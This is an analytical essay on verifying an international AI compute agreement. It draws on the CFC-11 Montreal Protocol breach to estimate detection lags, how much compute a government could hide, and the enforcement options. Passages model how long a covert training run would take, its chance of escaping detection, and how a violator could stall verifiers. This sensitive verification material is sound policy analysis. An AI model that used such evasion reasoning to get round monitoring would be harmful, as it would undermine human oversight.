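Regional data could have shortened the lag much more. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma, whose results hardly depend on the stratosphere, measured the gas throughout. Emissions from eastern China doubled while global emissions rose by only a quarter, so a team that calculated regional emissions every year would probably have noticed the increase by 2015 or 2016. No institution appears to have had that job, and the researchers who eventually did it published their results a year after the global finding.

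Measurements from the same two stations also showed that eastern China emitted more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride than expected after 2013. Both gases can leak when a plant makes CFC-11. Their emissions fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did and seem to follow CFC-11 production more closely, so a monitoring program that tracked all three gases might have detected a change sooner.

The delay behind the slowest result was purely institutional. The 27 air samples from Hebei that implied new production dated from spring 2016, but the analysis was not published until 2021, according to the references in Dreyfus and colleagues. By then the emissions had fallen. EIA's investigators had names of companies within weeks of the first *Nature* paper, and their method did not require them to wait for it.

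The CFC-11 breach might have stayed hidden for two or three years with the same instruments if regional analysis had been routine and investigators had been ready to follow it up. This estimate is an inference, and hindsight makes detection look easier than it was.

Very little of the delay in detecting a breach of an AI agreement would be physical. A data center gives off heat as soon as it runs, and a satellite can photograph the building before that. The delay would depend on whether somebody takes the picture, looks at it, and can get questions about it answered. Institutions can in principle shorten all of these steps, although a government hiding the site will try to lengthen them.

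### Other gaps between reports and measurements

One case is weak evidence of how long breaches usually last. Other ozone-depleting gases provide a few more cases, and Dreyfus and colleagues list several gases whose emissions exceeded what scientists expected from the treaty's limits.

| Gas | Discrepancy | Published | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12, CFC-113 | Possible excess emissions in 2014–2016 | 2021 | Unconfirmed |
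| CFC-114 | Possible new production in China in 2016 | 2021 | Rests on the 27 Hebei samples |
| CFC-113a, CFC-114a, CFC-115 | Emissions growing in 2010–2020 | 2023 | Probably lawful feedstock use |
| CFC-13, CFC-112a | Emissions growing in 2010–2020 | 2023 | Unknown |
| Carbon tetrachloride | High emissions after CFC production ended | 2016 | No link to a violation |

Emissions of CFC-113a rose by 244 percent between 2010 and 2020, and those of CFC-112a rose by 169 percent, although CFC-112a has no known current use. The lags in the table are approximate, since scientists may have noticed a problem some years before they published it. Still, gaps of three to seven years between an emission and a paper about it seem common.

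HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, is a useful comparison because governments had made specific claims about it. Reports from China and India implied that emissions should have fallen steeply after 2014 because factories were destroying the gas. In early 2020, a team of atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had instead reached a record in 2018, so the mismatch took about five years to become public. As with CFC-11, declarations disagreed with air measurements, but this was not a breach of the Montreal Protocol, whose requirement to destroy HFC-23 took effect only in 2020.

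CFC-11 now looks like one of the better outcomes. Investigators identified the region and some of the companies responsible, and emissions fell. The other discrepancies are mostly smaller, and several involve gases that companies may lawfully make as feedstock, so scientists can measure an excess of these gases without knowing whether anyone broke a rule. A verifier who found unexplained computing at a declared data center would be in a similar position.

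### The breaches nobody has found

All of these lags come from discrepancies that somebody noticed. Breaches that nobody has noticed are left out, so an average of the known cases makes detection look faster than it is.

The bias can be large. Suppose 100 covert breaches begin in the same year, each has the same chance of discovery every year, and discovery takes 20 years on average. After ten years, investigators will have found about 39 of them, with an average lag of 4.6 years, and the other 61 will still be going on. Anyone who studied only the 39 would conclude that detection takes less than five years on average.

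Nobody knows how many violations of the Montreal Protocol remain undiscovered. There is some reason to suspect a few, because most regions lacked good monitoring in 2019. Dreyfus and colleagues expect unreported production to happen again. The six-year lag for CFC-11 is therefore a poor estimate of the average, and probably too low if undiscovered breaches count.

### How quickly a secret run could finish

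The length of a training run follows from its size and the hardware:

*time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)*

For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100e, with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, this gives

*10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.*

On 10,000 H100e the run would take about 290 days. (These times are a little longer than those in the earlier comparison of thresholds, which assumed 50 percent utilization.)

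Clusters of the larger size already exist, and outsiders relying on public data might not know about all of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogs more than 500 systems, which it estimates are only 10 to 20 percent of the total.

The 29-day estimate may also be too long. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, or 1.3 × 10^15 useful operations per second per H100e. That is about three times the rate assumed here, presumably because Epoch AI counts faster, lower-precision arithmetic. At Epoch AI's rate, the estimate falls to nine days.

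Six years is a very long time in AI development. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which multiplies to almost 5,000 over six years. If the trend continued and a government learned of a secret record-sized training run six years late, the model would be tiny by current standards, and its owner would have had six years to build on it.

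### A simple model of the detection rate

To see how fast detection would have to be, suppose that a breach has the same chance of discovery in every week that it lasts. If the average lag is *L*, the chance that a breach lasting a time *t* stays hidden throughout is

*chance of escape = e^(−t ÷ L)*

where *e* is about 2.718. With an average lag of six years, a three-month run has a chance of escape of e^(−0.25 ÷ 6), or 96 percent. To catch 90 percent of three-month runs before they finish, the average lag would have to be 3 ÷ 2.3 months, or about 1.3 months. The table shows the chance of catching a run before it ends.

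| Average lag | Run of 29 days | Run of 3 months | Run of 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 1 year | 8% | 22% | 55% |
| 3 months | 27% | 63% | 96% |
| 1.3 months | 52% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A violator who can use ten times as many chips leaves investigators a tenth of the time to find the breach. A larger site is easier to see, which partly makes up for the lost time.

The assumption of a constant detection rate fits CFC-11 badly, because the chance of detecting the breach in global air measurements rose from almost nothing in its first year to near certainty after ten. An AI project would instead leave the most physical evidence before training began, when its managers bought chips and put up buildings. If construction and installation took 18 months and the training run took three, investigators who could notice the project at any point would have 21 months to catch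 it. With an average detection lag of six years, their chance of catching it would be 25 percent, compared with 4 percent if they could detect only the run. A violator could avoid the added exposure by using an existing, lawful data center.

A single case also cannot establish an average. Under this model, one observed lag of six years is unsurprising for any true average between about 2 and 117 years. (Outside that range, a lag so long or so short would occur less than 5 percent of the time.)

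Averages can also mislead because breaches differ. Suppose that half of all violators are careless, with an average lag of one month, and half are careful, with an average lag of 12 years. The overall average is still about six years, but investigators would catch 49 percent of three-month runs, compared with 4 percent if every violator had the same six-year average. Almost all of the runs they caught would belong to careless violators. A careful state, the kind the agreement was mainly written for, would still have a 98 percent chance of escaping detection.

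Despite these faults, the model is useful for setting a target. Whatever the exact distribution of lags, a system built to catch three-month runs has to produce results within weeks. In the CFC-11 case, only EIA's telephone calls worked that fast.

### How much compute could stay hidden

The time a violator needs depends on how many chips it can hide from verifiers. The most detailed public attempt to estimate this is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. *Plan A* presents the group's recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to locate the world's AI chips, move them into data centers that both sides can audit, and advance AI capabilities at the same controlled pace. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, from the 2030 date the group would otherwise expect in this story.

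The group and its commentators have quoted several figures for the hidden share that look inconsistent at first. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so shares can be converted to chips and vice versa.

| Figure | What it measures | H100e, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1.4% | What China could divert in the year before the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80 percent interval) | 200,000–2.8 million |
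| 1.5 million | The median size of such a project, before allowing for later detection | 0.75% of the total |
| About 500,000 | The project assumed in the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating | 0.25% of the total |
| 1.5% | What the search for existing chips would miss, in Astral Codex Ten's summary | 3 million |
| About 1% | Compute outside large data centers that a country could declare, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary | 2 million |

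The median is near the middle of the interval and the project in the story is toward the lower end, so the three are consistent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the project's interval, so it seems to be a rounded worst case. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers. That is a different measure, because chips in small sites are not necessarily secret and a violator might also divert chips from large ones.

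A member of MIRI's technical governance team independently guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would be missed under MIRI's proposed agreement, though he says nobody knows. His guess concerns a smaller stock of chips than the one in Plan A. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier AI chips today, and if each were one H100e, his range would be 0.05 to 2.5 percent of that stock. This contains Plan A's whole interval, but the overlap is weak evidence for either estimate because both ranges are very wide and largely judgment.

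Chips that are already hard to trace give some idea of how much computing power could be hidden. One Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s despite American export controls, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's later estimate for all smuggled chips was several times higher. These chips have many owners, so a government would have to gather them in one place, or connect several places, before using them for a single run.

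The next table shows how long hidden stocks of different sizes would take to complete each of two runs at 40 percent utilization. The larger run, 10^28 FLOP, is about what 2.5 million H100e (Epoch AI's projection for the largest run two years from now) could do in four months.

| Hidden H100e | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
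| 500,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 1.5 million | 2 days | 6 months |

A violator at the bottom of the MIRI range would need most of a year for one run of 10^26 FLOP and could not get near the frontier. With Plan A's median stock, a violator could finish a run of that size over a weekend and a frontier-sized one in six months. The amount of hidden compute therefore affects the tolerable lag as much as detection quality does.

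### Warning within weeks or a decade to spare

Daley sets the strictest standard, because the reference agreement is meant to give warning. He argues that a government gets no warning if it finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. A developer can copy a model in hours and store it anywhere, so closing the data center afterwards would not remove it. Daley wants chips to confirm what they are computing during training, and he wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. By his standard, the lag in detecting a breach has to be shorter than the training run.

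Plan A can accept a much longer lag because it focuses on a later event, when a hidden project develops AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects this to take more than a decade. A team member gave some of the reasoning in a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 blog post. A hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use lawful AI systems for its research, because their operators would monitor how people used them. The team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

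In the detection model, a violator's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on how much time it needs. With an average detection lag of six years, a three-month run escapes 96 percent of the time, but a ten-year project escapes only 19 percent of the time. An average lag of about 4.3 years would bring the ten-year figure below 10 percent. Someone who believes that a violator needs a decade could reasonably accept a system about as slow as the one that caught the CFC-11 makers, but if one run is enough, that system would almost always be too slow.

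The decade depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. MIRI's proposal cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If a hidden project benefited from all of that, it would make up a 30-fold shortfall in compute in just over three years, and would then be where the leading laboratories stood when the deal began. To stretch this to ten years, progress available to the project would have to slow to a factor of about 1.4 a year. (Reaching the level of top human experts would take longer in both cases, since the laboratories had not reached it either.)

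Plan A tries to bring about such a slowdown. Its lawful developers improve their systems mainly by adding chips rather than finding better algorithms, because new ideas, unlike new chips, would spread to a hidden project. One critic who replied to the AI Futures Project doubted this would be enough. He expects researchers to find and publish a learning method so efficient that modest hardware suffices, and he wants governments to restrict the sharing of such research. The team answered that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

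The evidence on how much compute algorithmic research needs does not clearly favor either side. The MIRI team member cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations had been developed with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so a hidden project could do a good deal of its own research. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and the project would be short of the chips needed to test them at scale. A Plan A team member adds that sudden breakthroughs far below the frontier's level of compute have been rare. This argument is reasonable for a period of a few years but weaker for the scenario's 14 years, during which millions of expert-level AI systems would be available for research.

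Plan A is more convincing about hardware. Under its agreement, a hidden project could not buy replacement chips, so its stock would shrink as chips failed. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how fast that happens. If 10 percent failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 H100e would have about 174,000 after ten years and would have done a little under two-thirds of the computing that an undiminished stock could do. Meanwhile, the lawful stock would grow and newer chips would be better. Chip failures would therefore noticeably handicap a ten-year project. But a three-month run would lose less than 3 percent of its chips at that rate, so failures would not help against the breach that worries Daley.

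Lawful progress has a larger effect. In Plan A, lawful AI systems keep improving and are available to everyone, so a hidden project has to improve faster to overtake them. Under an agreement that stopped progress, such as MIRI's, the hidden project could get ahead of everyone just by continuing. A participant in the online debate about Plan A made this comparison for a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little advantage in the first case and perhaps a great deal in the second. Breaches of a stricter agreement therefore have to be detected sooner. As a partial answer, a MIRI team member suggests that the authorities could run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they thought a violator might have, to learn how far the violator could have gotten. He has mixed feelings about the idea because the supervised project might itself produce the dangerous system.

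A low chance of success is also not enough to show that cheating would not be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project argues that a hidden project is not worthwhile because it has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. A reader objected that a government might want the agreement mainly to slow its rival down, and would then gain from cheating even if its own project never won. The team also estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before a hidden project could succeed. That makes a hidden stock of chips more attractive, since its owner would have a head start when the agreement ended. However, a government that cheated would risk ending an agreement that benefited it.

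Daley's standard seems right for the reference agreement, which provides only warning. Plan A's longer allowance makes sense for an agreement that keeps nearly all compute under joint control and lets lawful AI advance, provided that algorithmic progress slows. That slowdown is Plan A's weakest assumption, and a verifier could monitor it directly by tracking how much compute the best lawful systems need for a fixed set of abilities. If that amount kept falling threefold a year, the parties would need to shorten the lag or lower the threshold long before the decade ended.

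Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much risk the parties should accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. The ban the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to choose the size of training run to detect, the probability of detecting it and the deadline for doing so, and opponents could always ask for a smaller run or a shorter deadline.

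A deadline for detection also has to leave time for a response. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, questions whether the parties would respond even to a breach they had detected. Plan A relies partly on the threat that if one side cheated, the other would destroy its data centers. A side that did so could expect to lose its own data centers in return, so it might do nothing. In that case the detection lag would never end, however quickly satellites or whistleblowers revealed the breach, because the lag ends only when others have evidence they will act on.

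## Turning a finding into correction

The members of the Montreal Protocol never formally punished anyone for the CFC-11 violation, but emissions still fell. By 2019, about a year after the first public evidence, the world was emitting no more CFC-11 than before the rise. The members of an AI agreement would have to correct a breach at least as quickly, so it matters what caused this correction.

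### What the parties decided

The parties first discussed the finding at a working meeting in Vienna in July 2018. Tina Birmpili, who then ran the Ozone Secretariat, told them that illegal production of CFC-11 "demands decisive action", according to IISD. EIA had just published its interviews with Chinese foam makers, but Solar Daily reported that the parties would not consider punitive action until someone had independently verified the findings.

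Their first formal response came that November, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*. They asked their scientific panel to report on the emissions, TEAP to report on possible sources, and governments with relevant data to provide it by March 2019. They also asked all governments to enforce the ban and tell the Secretariat about possible violations that might help explain the emissions. They named no country and set no penalty.

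The only hint of a penalty came when the parties asked the Secretariat to review the treaty's compliance procedures together with the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for substitutes and had long supported China. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that this made financial penalties possible, though it could equally lead to more help with the cost of complying.

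In Rome a year later, the parties came closest to questioning China directly. Rigby and colleagues had by then traced much of the gas to Shandong and Hebei. The new decision, published by the Ozone Secretariat, still does not mention China. In it, the parties asked any government with information showing it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". They also asked governments to report how they had dealt with significant cases of illegal production, and expressed appreciation for a report China had already sent on its crackdown.

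The treaty has a formal non-compliance procedure. Another party, the Secretariat or the government concerned can refer a case to a committee of ten parties, which looks for a settlement. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled substances. No party appears to have started this procedure against China over CFC-11 or restricted trade because of it.

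One likely reason is that cases usually start from a country's own figures, and China's showed no excess. Another is that China was cooperating. Any punishment would have come after the correction, because by the time of the Rome meeting, Stephen Montzka and Sunyoung Park, a Korean atmospheric scientist, could present preliminary data implying that emissions had already fallen, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

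The parties also involved Chinese experts in establishing the facts. Hu Jianxin, the Peking University professor who had publicly doubted the scale of illegal use in 2019, sat on the advisory group for the scientific panel's final report, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). A government finds it harder to dismiss a report that its own country's experts helped oversee.

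### China's crackdown

In the summer of 2018, Chinese inspectors raided two secret plants in Liaoning and Henan provinces. They seized and destroyed 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials, according to Cooling Post. It also reported that police had arrested three people after a raid on an illegal CFC plant. Inspectors checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten, all of them suppliers of ready-mixed foam ingredients.

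Officials seized little of the illegal CFC-11. China Daily reported that between 2010 and mid-2018 they uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances, 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale. The 14 cases that involved CFC-11 yielded 84 tonnes. TEAP's yearly ranges imply that secret plants around the world made at least 250,000 tonnes over the same period. Even if only 40 percent of that was made in China, officials seized less than a tenth of one percent of it. If enforcement ended the breach, it mostly did so by scaring producers into stopping, or through closures that do not appear in these figures.

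China then turned to the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. The reaction needs at least 1.12 tonnes of it to make a tonne of CFC-11, so the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year that TEAP estimated would have required about 45,000 to 78,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 Chinese companies made carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, so officials could monitor all of them, but not the thousands of foam makers.

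From June 2019, the environment ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 companies, according to a report by China that the Ozone Secretariat circulated. By the end of September it had sent 320 people in seven two-week rounds, or about three per company at a time, and they worked through the holidays. They checked how much carbon tetrachloride each company made, stored, converted and sold. By then, seven companies had also installed online monitoring, which was to become mandatory for all producers in 2020.

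China also planned to start building stations to measure ozone-depleting gases in the air, possibly in 2021, and set aside 10 million yuan ($1.45 million) for research. Such stations can help Chinese officials find offenders. Other governments could treat the data as independent evidence only if they could check it.

### How far emissions fell

The main evidence of correction is the pair of papers that *Nature* published in February 2021. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by only 0.3 percent a year in 2017 and 2018, but the decline sped up to 0.7 percent a year around the beginning of 2019. The extra 0.4 percent of the roughly 5.57 million tonnes in the air is about 22,000 tonnes a year, which is close to the reported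 fall in emissions, although changes in the winds may account for some of the faster decline.

Emissions from eastern China fell by 10 ± 3 gigagrams a year between 2014–2017 and 2019, a little over half of the global fall. The rest of the fall, like the rest of the rise, happened somewhere without a monitoring station nearby. Its timing is mild evidence that the remaining illegal gas also came from China, or that foreign users bought it there, since unconnected producers in another country would have had less reason to stop in the same year. But the errors in these estimates are large enough that the fall outside eastern China may have been small.

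Later evidence is encouraging but indirect. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, took the continuing decline as evidence that China's phase-out had worked. Factories that make CFC-11 tend to produce CFC-12 as well, so a large revival of secret production would probably have shown up in the study's data, unless the producers captured the CFC-12. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme are due to release their next full assessment at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

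### Whether pressure caused the fall

The order of events supports part of what most accounts say, which is that scientists exposed the breach, reporters and EIA found some of the culprits, and China stopped them. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the crackdown, and Montzka told the outlet, "We raised a red flag."

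| Date | Exposure and enforcement | Production and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | Occasional raids on CFC-11 plants | Secret production in eastern China probably starts to fall |
| May to August 2018 | First *Nature* paper, EIA and *New York Times* reports, raids, 1,172 inspections | Global emissions still high |
| November 2018 | The parties' first decision | |
| Around the beginning of 2019 | | The concentration starts to fall faster |
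| May and June 2019 | Rigby and colleagues locate the source, and inspectors move into the 16 carbon tetrachloride companies | Eastern China emits about 5 gigagrams over the whole year |

The global decline was already speeding up when Rigby and colleagues traced the gas to two provinces and when China put inspectors into the carbon tetrachloride companies. These steps may have kept production from resuming, but they came too late to start the decline. The parties' decision of November 2018 also came too late to explain much of it. If outside pressure was responsible, it came mainly from the publicity of May and June 2018 and the inspections that followed within weeks.

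Some of the fall may have begun earlier. The earlier decline in eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018. If so, some producers had stopped before the world knew about them. China's national campaign against industrial pollution, which sent central inspectors to Hebei in 2016 and Shandong in 2017, could explain this. CFC-11 emissions might then have stayed high for a while as foam makers used up their stocks.

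The case of HFC-23 shows that publicity does not always work. The gap between its reported and measured emissions has been public since early 2020, but the parties were still discussing it in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged members to share data voluntarily. EIA traced CFC-11 to particular companies, but nobody has done so for the excess HFC-23. The comparison suggests that exposure works better when a government knows which companies to raid.

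Publicity probably sped up the end of CFC-11 production and made it harder to restart, but it is less clear that publicity started the decline. Nobody can say how much longer the factories would have kept producing if the breach had stayed secret, because there is only one case and no comparable region where that happened.

### What remained open

The parties had agreed in 2018 to quantify, locate and halt the emissions, and they halted most of them. Three years after the discovery, the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the bank were still unknown (EIA, 2021). By 2019, the bank in eastern China may have been as much as 112 gigagrams larger than before 2013. If a fiftieth of that increase leaked each year, it would add about 2 gigagrams to the region's annual emissions, which were 5 gigagrams in 2019. Most of the producers have never been publicly identified, and no finding about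 which officials knew has been made public.

Correcting the offenders took about a year, but eight years have not been enough to correct the weaknesses in the treaty system that missed them. The parties passed a decision on atmospheric monitoring in 2021 and two more in the following two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances*. In Kigali they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, even as voluntary tools.

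### Why embarrassment may have been enough

China changed course without any formal sanction, and a simple comparison helps to explain why. A government gains from tolerating a breach if

*gain to the government > chance of exposure × cost of exposure*

The Chinese state gained almost nothing by looking away from CFC-11 production. The price gap between CFC-11 and the legal substitute saved foam makers perhaps $10 million a year, and none of that went to the state. Exposure damaged a record of compliance that China had built up since joining the treaty in 1991, and even a modest loss of reputation outweighed the benefit of looking away. The Multilateral Fund's support may also have made exposure more damaging, so reputation was perhaps not the only incentive to act.

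Compliance was also cheap. Foam makers could buy a legal substitute at a slightly higher price, so the government could enforce the ban without closing an industry. Closing a factory ended its production of the gas, and the stations in Korea and Japan that had recorded the increase could confirm that it was reversed.

A company that trained a large AI model without its government's knowledge would fit this pattern fairly well. The government would gain little from the run and could stop it. The company would also have a lawful alternative, since under the reference agreement it could declare the run and accept monitoring. Exposure by outsiders might be enough to make the government act, as it may have been for CFC-11.

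Little of this holds when the state is the violator. The state would receive the gain, which might include a military advantage or a lead its rival could not quickly close. Declaring the run would not be a real substitute, because secrecy would often be the point of the project. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the loss from exposure has to be more than five times the gain to deter cheating, and a government that expects a decisive lead may not believe the damage to its reputation would be that large. It may also expect to finish the run before it is exposed. The reference agreement would have only two members, so fewer governments would have a direct interest in condemning a violator than under the Montreal Protocol.

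### A model outlasts its data center

Stopping a factory stops the harm except from the gas already made, which nobody can copy and which only dwindles. By one estimate, which assumes a mid-range amount of unreported production, about 980,000 tonnes of the CFC-11 still in foams and equipment will escape between 2025 and 2100, an average of 13,000 tonnes a year.

A trained model is a file. DeepSeek-R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on a single disk. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes. Closing the data center would not delete the copies. No instrument could confirm that a government had deleted them all, so the other side would have to take the word of a government that had just lied.

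By removing chips, inspectors could limit how widely a violator used an illegal model, but they could not stop all use of it. Running thousands of copies for research or cyberattacks takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer. Nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold DeepSeek-R1, and MIRI's proposal would allow anyone to keep 16 outside monitored facilities.

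Time may also reduce the damage. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, a secret model that matched the largest of its day would have used only about one-seventeenth as much compute as the largest models two years later. An agreement that halted progress, such as the one MIRI has proposed, would remove this remedy.

Since deletion cannot be verified, the parties might do better with remedies that do not depend on it. The violator could let the other side study the model, or accept monitors on all its large clusters for some years. The injured government could also train an equivalent model, which would remove the violator's lead but leave the world with two of the systems that the agreement was supposed to control. These remedies are inferences from the problem, and each requires the violator to cooperate or the injured party to accept a worse position than it had before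 the breach.

### Deciding the consequences in advance

The Montreal parties adopted their first decision six months after the first *Nature* paper and their next one eighteen months after it. In those first six months, a violator of an AI agreement could complete two three-month training runs. Daley therefore proposes that the two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences. These might begin with a demand for an explanation within days, continue with managed access, and end with the suspension of other commitments. The parties would then not have to work out a response during a crisis with the accused government in the room.

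A violator can use the definition of a significant breach to work out how much it can get away with. The parties can partly address this by setting the threshold well below the size of training run they fear, so that they can tolerate the violations that fall under it. It is harder to make sure that anyone imposes the consequences. A government that finds a breach may prefer to keep quiet if the agreement still benefits it, and in an agreement with two members there is no third member to press for a response. Agreeing on the definition and consequences in advance would save time and prevent arguments about what the rules meant, but it would not make governments willing to act.

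### Sanctions and force

Scher and colleagues at MIRI go much further because they think a single successful violation could kill everyone. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members of their proposed coalition could use force to stop a dangerous project, even in a country that had not joined.

This threat may not be believable against a nuclear-armed state. An attack on a Chinese or American data center could start a war far worse than most outcomes the attacker was trying to prevent, and the evidence behind the attack could be wrong. But if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as the MIRI team assumes, then even a serious risk of war is the smaller danger, and a threat can deter even if it might not be carried out.

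The argument is consistent, but it depends on the violator sharing its rival's belief that the system is dangerous, which is unlikely. A government that secretly builds such a system presumably expects to control it, so it will not understand why its rival would risk a war to stop it, and may conclude that the threat is a bluff. The threat works best between governments that already agree about the danger, and those are the least likely to cheat. Against the rest, enforcement would have to rely mostly on sanctions, which act slowly, so a training run that takes weeks could finish before they have much effect.

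### Acting on doubtful evidence

Every response also depends on how sure the parties are. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a verifier who gets an ambiguous result from one layer can check it against others. The arithmetic of evidence shows how much this can help:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is if there is a breach*

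Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 percent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a site hides an undeclared run. They then find a power pattern that is ten times as likely if there is such a run as if there is not.

| Independent findings, each ten times likelier under a breach | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 34% |
| Two | 84% |
| Three | 98% |

After one finding, the suspicion is still wrong about two times out of three. One finding is reason enough to ask questions or request a visit, but imposing sanctions would be reckless, and attacking even more so. After three findings, most governments would want to act. The CFC-11 case developed in a similar way, as global measurements, EIA's interviews and regional measurements each made the innocent explanations harder to believe, but this took a year.

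This works only if the findings are independent. Three instruments that rely on the same mistaken assumption about how chips use power are not much better than one. A violator can also exploit a patient verifier by answering each query slowly, with a plausible excuse, until the run is over.

The parties could respond by treating delay itself as evidence, much as Baker and colleagues would treat a failure to report a violation as a possible sign of complicity. A refusal is stronger evidence when honest governments rarely refuse. If a cheating government turns inspectors away 80 percent of the time and an honest one does so 40 percent of the time to protect military secrets, a refusal only doubles the odds of a breach. In the example above, it would raise the probability from 34 to 51 percent. If honest governments almost never refused, because they had agreed on protected ways to show inspectors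 what was in the building, a refusal would be close to proof.
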